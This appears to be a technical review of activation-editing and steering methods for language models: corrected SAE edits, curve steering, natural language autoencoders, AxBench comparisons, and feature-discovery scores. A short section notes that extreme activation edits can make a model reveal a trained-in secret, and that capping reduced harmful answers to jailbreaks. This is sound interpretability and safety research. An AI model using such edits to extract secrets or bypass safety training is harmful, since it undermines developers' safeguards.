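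Training took at most 5.6 days on one GPU, but the learned region is only approximate. Luo and colleagues compared real and generated activations using the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two samples. For Llama 8B, the distance from real activations was 5.93 for generated activations, 6.91 for SAE reconstructions and 2.60 for another set of real activations. The correction also changes unedited activations, which raises the model's loss by 0.05. Experimenters should therefore compare a corrected edit with a run that has the correction but no edit.

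The method also processes each token separately and never receives the original activation without noise, so it can return an activation that would be ordinary in another text but is wrong for this prompt. The graders' scores measure only the quality of the output, so they do not show that the model computes it from the corrected activation in its usual way.

### Steering along a curve

If natural activations lie on a curve, the edit can follow it. On the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted through the average activation for each answer, every position $u$ corresponds to an activation $s(u)$. To steer from position $u_0$ to position $u_1$, they use

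$$\pi(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

If the weekdays lie on a circle and an edit follows that circle from Monday to Thursday, its halfway point is on the circle, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the edit follows a straight line, its halfway point is near the centre.

They also fitted a curve to the model's natural output probabilities and measured how far steering moved the outputs from it, accumulated over the whole path:

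| Task | Distance when steering along the curve | Distance when steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones. The researchers then reversed the test and searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is good evidence that the model's later layers respond to the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that curves had a similar advantage for steering a model's predictions between bell-shaped distributions with different averages.

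Finding the curve is the difficult part. Weekdays are an easier case because their order is known and the model states the day directly as its answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, whose shape nobody knows in advance, and that all their edits target the output instead of an intermediate step in a computation.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, address part of this problem with an autoencoder that learns the geometry without labelled averages or a prescribed order. Their method reached the intended answer in all four arithmetic tasks they tried, but they claim it takes more natural paths than other methods only for tasks with fewer possible answers. Curved paths also aren't always better than straight ones. *Curveball Steering* (2026), which adapts the steering direction to the region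 the activation is in, did worse than a straight line on a dataset about corrigibility.

### The Counterfactual Latent loss

Instead of correcting an edit afterwards, one can train the edit to land near natural activations. Grant and colleagues do this with the *Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss*. Suppose an experimenter wants to change the subject of a sentence from singular to plural and keep the past tense. The CL vector $h_{CL}$ is the average activation over real prompts that already have both properties, a plural subject and the past tense. If the edited activation is $\hat{h}$, the loss is

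$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac12 \|\hat{h} - h_{CL}\|^2 - \frac12\, \frac{\hat{h}\cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat{h}\|\,\|h_{CL}\|} .$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as it. The researchers add a multiple of this loss to the usual objective of distributed alignment search.

They tested the idea mostly on synthetic data. They generated activations for ten classes, arranged in a grid along two feature dimensions, with 16 further dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to identify the class. They then learned one set of edits from behaviour alone and another from a version of the CL loss that compares only the parts of the activation that carry the variables. The earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations along the feature dimensions was 0.032 with the behavioural objective and 0.007 with the CL loss. Accuracy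 was similar, at 99.7% and 99.9% respectively.

Edits with lower divergence also transferred better. When Grant and colleagues learned edits on one group of classes and tested them on another, accuracy was higher with the CL loss. Across 30 data points, higher divergence during training predicted lower accuracy on the new classes, with an $R^2$ of 0.73. The correlation is strong, but it comes from a single family of artificial tasks.

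The language-model test used Boundless distributed alignment search on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. A small weight on the CL loss reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. The original dataset had few suitable targets, so the researchers had to generate a matching text for each intervention.

Grant and colleagues did not test edits to SAE features. Applying the loss to such edits would not be straightforward, because the loss trains the direction of the edit, and an SAE's decoder directions are fixed before editing starts. A researcher would also need labels for every property that the edit should change or preserve.

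Averaging is another weakness. If an experimenter specified only "class A" in the ReLU network, the target would be the average of that class's two natural activations, and this midpoint has a score of 0. Grant and colleagues say that reducing the size of a divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate them.

### Checks on an edit

No remedy is certain to work, so an experimenter also needs to test the edit itself. A *dose–response curve* plots the behaviour against the strength of the edit, starting from zero, with the feature's natural maximum marked. If the effect appears below that maximum, the experimenter does not have to extrapolate from extreme states. It also helps to plot performance on an unrelated task, because *Why Steering Works* models capability as decaying when steering moves activations away from natural ones. If the expected behaviour appears only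 at strengths where performance on the other task collapses, the edit may simply have damaged the model.

Random directions show how much effect any edit of the same length would have. An error-preserving edit adds a different amount on each token, so the control should match it token by token. Other features make better controls than evenly spread noise, because models are often less sensitive to such noise. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, uses random features as controls. A feature can move an activation along the persona axis merely because its direction is similar to the axis. The researchers therefore fitted a line predicting the random features' shift from that similarity, and used it as a baseline for the features they were studying.

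Re-encoding the edited activation can reveal features that the edit switched on by accident, though it does not show negative strengths. It is more informative when the experimenter compares the result with a natural example. For instance, if the Golden Gate Bridge feature normally appears with features for San Francisco and suspension bridges, the experimenter can check whether the edited activation has them too.

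The experimenter can also compare the units active after the edit with those active in natural runs on the same concept. Because hundreds of units may differ between any two prompts, a list of newly active units proves little. A better test is to hold those units at their original values and repeat the edit. In the ReLU network, holding the third unit at zero removes the patch's effect on B1 but not on B2, which correctly identifies the hidden pathway. Many current models use smoother functions than ReLU, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold for calling a unit active.

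Grant and colleagues propose a more direct test of the unnatural part of an edit. They project the edited activation onto a surface fitted to its natural neighbours, subtract this projection from the edited activation, and add the remainder to many natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, they classify the divergence as harmless. The test can be too strict. In the ReLU network, the remainders for B1 and B2 are $(0, 0, 0, -0.5)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 0.5)$. Adding either one to A1 changes its score from 0.25 to 0.5, so the test rejects both patches, including the one that works through an ordinary unit.

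Like the other checks here, this one can also be too lenient if the natural activations come from too few contexts. The prompts should therefore vary in topic, length, language and task, and include cases where the edit should have no effect. Grant and colleagues concede that testing every context is infeasible, but think large and varied test sets are enough for many practical projects.

### When an off-distribution edit is the right test

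Some questions can be answered even when an edit produces an unnatural activation. Suppose developers train a model to keep a password secret, and an extreme edit makes it print the password. The password must have been stored in the model, because neither the edit nor chance could have supplied it. The argument is weaker if the edit could have supplied the content, as when a bridge feature makes a model talk about bridges.

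Such a result shows what the model could do, but not whether any prompt would make it do so. Mishra and colleagues prove that prompts almost surely never reproduce a steered activation, but a prompt might still lead to the same output through a different activation. For someone worried about attackers who can edit the model's activations, the result is relevant even if no such prompt exists.

Staying close to ordinary activations also matters less when control is the only aim. In *The Assistant Axis*, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. The researchers capped eight neighbouring layers in one model and sixteen in another, and chose the settings by their results. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers can judge the method by the model's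 answers without knowing which pathway produced them. The developer still has to test it on the kinds of conversation people will have with the model, because an edit that is safe in one context can change behaviour in another.

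## What happens when the edit is made to a text description of the activation?

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature strengths, so an experimenter edits the activation by changing words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar one. Words are easier to edit than features, but the model still receives a vector, which can be just as unnatural as one from an SAE edit.

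### Training the two models

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The *activation reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, then applies a learned matrix and constant to its own activation at the last token to estimate the original activation.

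Let $u$ be the activation rescaled to length 1, $z$ the description, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstructor's estimate. Training the two models together minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|u - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\,\big].$$

The reconstructor learns by regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it samples words and the gradient of the reconstruction error cannot pass through the sampling step. Descriptions that lead to a smaller error get a higher reward and become more probable.

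This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During joint training, they also penalise the verbalizer for drifting from this initial style.

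They measure reconstruction by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE),

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|u - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u - \bar{u}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The initial training on summaries typically reaches 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reach 0.6–0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what one would get by guessing the average every time.

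Editing the English only makes sense if its ordinary meaning, and not a private code, carries the information between the two models. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

### From changed words to a changed activation

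An edit has five steps:

1. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of the activation $h$.
2. The experimenter changes some of the words, which gives a second text $z'$.
3. The reconstructor turns both texts into vectors.
4. The experimenter subtracts one from the other: $\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z)$.
5. The experimenter rescales the difference and adds it to the original activation:

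$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|} .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector as a share of the activation's own length.

This is the error-preserving edit used with SAEs, except that the reconstructor replaces the decoder and step 5 adds rescaling. Anything the description left out therefore stays in the activation.

The subtraction also removes much of the effect of false statements that appear in both texts. For example, Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), shows a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that does not contain it. The phrase also appears in a description that the researchers edited to change a rhyme. They left the phrase unchanged, so its contributions to the two reconstructions should largely cancel. They need not cancel exactly, because the reconstructor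 is a language model and the effect of one word can depend on the others. An SAE feature, by contrast, has the same decoder direction whatever else is active.

If the reconstructor responds wrongly to the new words, the mistake is part of $\Delta$, and subtraction cannot remove it. A high FVE is little evidence that $\Delta$ is correct, because FVE measures how well unedited descriptions rebuild activations, and the remaining error can be much larger than the change an edit makes to the reconstruction. Denamganaï (2026) measured both for a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The reconstruction was typically 22 degrees away from the true activation, while changing one token of the description moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees.

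Rescaling then magnifies the difference, including any error in it. Two vectors of length 1 that are 1.6 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 0.028. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the edit would stretch this difference to about 18 times its length. Edits that change many words need less stretching, but the experimenter still chooses the final length.

The result can therefore be off-distribution for the same reasons as any other additive edit. Even a natural "mouse" activation might be in a context that would never produce it, because the earlier tokens keep their original activations.

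### The rabbit and the mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". Earlier work found that Claude Haiku 3.5 already represented this rhyme as a candidate at the end of the first line, and the NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit repeatedly.

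The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description, and added the resulting difference only at the line break. At strengths of $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings and were about equally frequent.

The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may have more influence at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be rebuilt imperfectly by the reconstructor. They conclude that NLA descriptions are causally related to the output, roughly as SAE features sometimes are, but they do not claim to improve on other steering methods.

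They also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, scaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where the earlier work had located the planning. The Haiku result is stronger evidence than the steering result because the experimenter doesn't choose a steering strength, and the replacement keeps only the original activation's length.

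The added vector might make "mouse" and "house" more likely without changing a plan, because both words appeared in the edited description. The description also wrongly gave "rabbit" as the last word of the first line, which ends in "it", so the edit changed a false claim about the first line as well as a correct prediction about the second.

A second experiment addresses the worry about word promotion. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the system prompt, averaged the differences over five descriptions, and added the result at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it never gave a non-numeric answer. Because the edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty",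 they conclude that the description captures the model's belief about the situation, and that the model chooses its number based on that belief.

A simpler explanation is that the edit merely disrupted the information about the reward, rather than turning the reward into a penalty. Either change could have the same effect, because without the system prompt the model always gives an odd number, as the user asks. Random vectors are a weak control for this, since they may not disrupt that particular information. Replacing "reward" with an unrelated word would be a better control. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that the experiment does not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

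### Shortening a model's reasoning

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a single-author preprint, used text edits to make a model reason more briefly. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often check it in a paragraph that begins with a word such as "Wait". Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and took one correct solution to a competition problem, with 35 places where the model was about to start such a check. At each place, Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of the description, which predicted what would come next, with a fixed text predicting that the solution would simply continue.

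This gives 35 differences $\Delta_i$, which the method combines into one direction of length 1:

$$N = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_i/\|\Delta_i\|}{\big\|\sum_i \Delta_i/\|\Delta_i\|\big\|} .$$

It adds $N$ at every paragraph break in the reasoning after the first 256 tokens, with $\alpha = 1$, so the added vector has the same norm as the activation. Neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor runs at this stage.

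On GSM8K's 1,319 school mathematics test questions, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Equally large edits in random directions did not shorten the output. But a prompt asking for concise answers cut tokens by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy, so the practical gain is modest.

On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in all four Qwen3 models tested, and the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. Vitenko suspects that the edit removes checks that hard problems need, but the experiments don't separate this from other damage done by steering. The switches into Chinese suggest that at least some of the effect has little to do with the meaning of the edit. They also make the count of checking paragraphs less reliable, because it is based only on English words.

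The NLA was also much less accurate on reasoning traces, the kind of text that VERS edits, with an FVE of 0.30 compared with 0.63 on web and chat text. The token savings show that a poor reconstruction can still produce a useful difference, but it makes the description a less reliable guide to what the edit changed.

A smaller test provides better evidence that the wording matters. Vitenko applied one edit at one paragraph break, with $\alpha = 0.25$, and counted how often the next paragraph began by expressing doubt:

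| What was added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Where there was room for a change, each edit changed the next paragraph in the direction its text described, while the random vector did not. Vitenko ran the test at a quarter of the strength used in the main experiments, because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. The test therefore supports the view that the text's meaning caused the changes at that low strength, but gives much weaker support for this at full strength.

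In longer runs, the effects matched the wording of the edits less closely. A direction built from the edit predicting doubt, at the same 35 places, did not clearly increase doubt. Subtracting $N$ instead of adding it nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs at $\alpha = 0.25$. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.022, even though they came from texts with opposite predictions. Vitenko notes that the method does not require the directions to be opposite. The original descriptions already predicted doubt at many of these places, so the edit predicting doubt may have changed little.

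### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective rewards the wrong property, because the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it without explaining what it does.

A description might have two clauses, one stating that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second makes a claim about the activation's role in the computation, but it affects the score only by changing the reconstruction, so a false claim that produced the same reconstruction would get the same score.

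Denamganaï's experiment supports part of this argument. It used the reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The verbalizer's description matched better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original matched better only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes chance.

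The geometry explains why the score is so insensitive. The small movement caused by the edit was almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating these small angles as sides of a right triangle gives

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06,$$

so an edit that moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees increases the error by only about 0.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured the same increase for descriptions with one false claim. Switching to the description of another activation increased it by about 24 degrees.

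The experiment covers only one NLA, and the single-claim comparison uses only 35 conversations. It also assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim should make no systematic difference, which would push the result towards 50%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the claims in NLA descriptions against the source text, and found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

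Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. This suggests the objective favours truth to some extent. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the activation. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

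Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one NLA from implausible descriptions. After training, its FVE was 0.68, close to the 0.70 of an ordinary NLA. A language model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. An NLA can therefore reconstruct activations well from mostly implausible text.

The descriptions can still contain real information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts such as an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims in the descriptions by adding a reward for factual accuracy in a short final phase of training. When they applied that reward throughout training, the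 descriptions became vague.

The same study found that better reconstruction does not always make an NLA more useful. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. A description that correctly explained an activation's role should help with at least some of these predictions.

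### What a successful text edit shows

A successful edit shows that the added vector affects the model at that layer and token. If random vectors of the same length don't have that effect, the vector's direction matters too. A successful edit also shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction that the model responds to, which is useful for steering.

The edit's success is much weaker evidence that the original description was correct. The reconstructor began as a copy of the model's layers, so its activation for text about a mouse probably contains much of what the model represents when it processes such text. Subtracting the activation for the rabbit text could give a direction that promotes mice over rabbits even if the verbalizer had never seen the original activation.

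VERS gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Directions built from different solutions and different numbers of edited places had pairwise cosines of 0.93 to 0.999, while directions built from five paraphrases of the replacement text had an average cosine of only 0.754. The direction therefore depended more on the words Vitenko wrote than on which activations the verbalizer had described. Vitenko did not test whether the descriptions were needed, but suggests giving the reconstructor hand-written texts about checking and continuing in their place.

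Šekrst and Geld argue that the vector added in the reward experiment carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The same edit could work whether the original activation encodes a belief, the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular answer.

They nevertheless propose text edits as a check that needs few resources. An experimenter would change one clause of a description and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for the clause. If it does, the experimenter would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the clause implies. This would catch some empty explanations, but a clause could pass because the reconstructor responds to the new words, whether or not the old ones were true.

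A better version would make the same word change in a description of an unrelated activation. If that works equally well, the original description contributed little. The experimenter could also compare $\Delta$ with the difference between real activations, for example those at the line breaks of couplets that the model ends with "mouse" and with "rabbit". Agreement would show that the text edit reproduces a change that occurs in the model on ordinary input, and the length of the real difference would indicate how large the edit should be.

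## How well do feature edits change behaviour in practice?

A prompt is often enough to change a model's behaviour. Vitenko's text edits shortened a model's reasoning, for example, but a prompt achieved most of the same reduction with less loss of accuracy. In a large 2025 benchmark, edits to SAE features did much worse than prompting and several other simple methods. Later work considerably improved the scores of feature edits by choosing better features, but prompting still scores higher.

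### Scoring a steered answer

A steered answer can leave out the concept, ignore the user's request, or be badly written. Stronger steering usually makes the concept more prominent but worsens the other two problems. An evaluation therefore needs to measure all three, because a model steered towards bridges could score well on the concept by repeating "bridge" indefinitely, and an unsteered model could score well on the other two.

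Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, have a language model rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it follows the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the ratings is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who use the same scoring, give examples. When they steered a model with a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gave an overall score of 0 rather than the ordinary average of 1. When they steered with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the reader to drink responsibly. That answer scored 2, 2 and 1, or 1.5 overall.

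The second answer scored high even though its advice has nothing to do with the question. A high score means that the model did the task and mentioned the concept, but the answer may still not be one anyone would want.

### The AxBench result

The concepts in AxBench come from the published descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of two layers in the 2B and 9B models. For each concept they sampled ten instructions, using five to choose the steering strength and five to measure the score. The results for the 9B model were:

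| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting doesn't act on a particular layer, but its two scores differ slightly because each layer has its own list of concepts.

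An answer scores zero if any of its three ratings is zero, and otherwise scores between 1 and 2. The average of 0.191 for SAE-steered answers at layer 20 therefore means that at most 19% of them had no zero ratings. With prompting, at least 54% of answers had none.

The comparison with prompting may be unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to expect a feature edit to win, but it doesn't help someone choose a method or explain why SAE features also did worse than a simple difference between averages, which edits the same activations.

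### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature's description usually summarises the text that activates it, so the description can be accurate even if strengthening the feature doesn't make the model write about the concept described. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish *input features*, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from *output features*, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes.

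They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would make most likely if the model converted it directly into next-token predictions. The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among these 20. For the *output score*, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by ten times the highest feature strength on that prompt. They then compute

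$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\, p ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ caused by the edit.

Steering can work better with features that promote a word in the output than with features that respond to a word in the input. Feature 9508 at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When this feature is steered at a suitable strength, the model continues "She saw a" with a coherent description of a girl whose hair is a mess.

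Few of the 6,800 randomly chosen features from the 2B and 9B models had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Features in the layers between mostly scored low on both, so neither category describes them well.

Arad and colleagues then steered with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how often the 20 tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. They appeared about 0.5–0.6 times per continuation on average across all features, and 1.1–1.4 times for features with an output score of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes one of the same 20 tokens. The score is also likely to miss features for things like tone or style, which have no characteristic words.

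AxBench is a more independent test. On the 9B model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, roughly three times the original SAE results. Without this filter, Arad and colleagues' SAE steering already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for about 70% of the improvement at layer 20 but only a quarter at layer 31. Other differences in their set-up account for the rest. Filtering out features presumably also removes their concepts from the test, whereas the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all 500 concepts.

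### The reply to AxBench

In a reply subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines", Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the features. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and used these tags as labels instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. They matched features to tags by checking whether a feature was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens to predict the tag. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score above 0.001, then took the 50 best matches.

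They also chose a separate strength for each feature, testing 20 instructions at every strength. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features. AxBench's own description, in which the instructions are sampled for each concept, could also mean that it chose a separate strength for each, so it is unclear how much this changed.

With these labels, steering on several forums scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. The improvement also appeared at a layer that was not used to develop the method. Scores for 100 random features with their published labels were broadly consistent with AxBench's low scores, which suggests that the choice of features and labels caused much of the gain. Even with their published labels, features chosen by the new method steered better than random ones.

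However, the LoRA score isn't directly comparable, because it comes from AxBench's concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't retrain LoRA on theirs. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because they are simpler, and LoRA might too. Prompting still beat feature steering overall. The gap nearly closed only for the concept rating, so features could introduce the right topic but damaged the rest of the answer more than prompting did. The method also didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

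The two studies also test different things. AxBench starts with a list of concepts and measures how well each method produces them, whereas the reply searches a large set of features and finds some that steer well. The reply's results are enough for a researcher who can use any working feature, but a developer who needs a particular concept may find no good feature for it.

Some of the scores are doubtful. A model steered with a feature for Spain wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave higher scores than a language model on some aspects, but there was no clear evidence of bias towards either steering method.

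Steering with many SAE features at once can beat a simple baseline on some tasks. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares several ways of choosing features with a baseline that steers using the difference between average activations (the difference vector). On a sentiment task with Llama 2 7B, the unsteered model succeeded 38% of the time. The difference vector raised this to 45%, and the best ordinary SAE method raised it to 66%, with slightly lower fluency. Adding features with similar decoder directions raised it to 67%. But on a task about conflicting knowledge with Gemma 2 2B, none of the SAE methods beat the difference vector. The comparison doesn't include prompting, and it measures only success and fluency, so an answer could score well while doing the task poorly in other ways.

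### What activation statistics leave open

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by measuring which ones are more active when the behaviour occurs. They may rank features by correlation, or fit a linear *probe* that predicts the model's output from a feature's activation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such measurements do not, in general, determine what will happen when someone edits the feature.

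Suppose the activations on three prompts are $(1, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and the outputs are 1, 2 and 3. The later layers might compute $F(h) = h_1$, but they might also compute

$$F_t(h) = h_1 + t\,h_2$$

for any number $t$. All of these functions give the same outputs on the three prompts because $h_2$ is always zero. Now take a feature with the decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its readings are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, which correlate perfectly with the output, and a probe would predict that adding one unit of the feature raises the output by $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. The actual change is $0.6 + 0.8t$. If $t = -2$, the output falls by 1.

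The proof generalises this example. If the average edit moves the activation even slightly outside the span of differences between the observed activations, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. Computing other statistics from the same activations and outputs cannot narrow this range.

Researchers who have the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues define the *intervention attribution* of an edit $\Delta$ as

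$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot \nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the activation, $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output, and the average runs over prompts. It takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

The theorem matters in practice only if edits leave the observed span. Guo and colleagues report that they almost always do, and that the median share of a steering edit's length outside the span is nearly one across their models. The share is this high largely because the samples are small. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and no group used in the evaluation had more than eleven prompts. Differences between eleven activations span at most ten dimensions. In GPT-2, where an activation has 768 numbers at each position, a random direction would on average have only $10/768$, or 1.3%, of its squared length inside a ten-dimensional span. Guo and colleagues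 note that a small observed span doesn't mean that natural activations in general have few dimensions. With enough varied prompts, the span could include every direction, and the theorem's counterexample would no longer apply.

A feature's importance ranking can be a poor guide to the effect of ablating it. Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues selected 39 features for this task using a statistical method that scores features by their importance for predicting the output while allowing for dependence between them. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both results closely. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't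 show how often this happens.

The main experiments are more informative. They cover four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For steering by one unit, the attribution was typically only 3–5% of the effect that the probe implied. When the researchers steered by a small amount, the observed effect matched the attribution almost exactly. For ablations that had any effect, they compared the predicted direction of the change with the actual one:

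| Model | Gradient had the right sign | Probe had the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The scoring counts a prediction of zero as wrong, which makes the probe appear to do much worse than a coin toss. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a clear attribution but a probe prediction at or near zero. A probe that averages over positions would avoid most of these cases, but Guo and colleagues tried one and found that it still overstated the effects overall.

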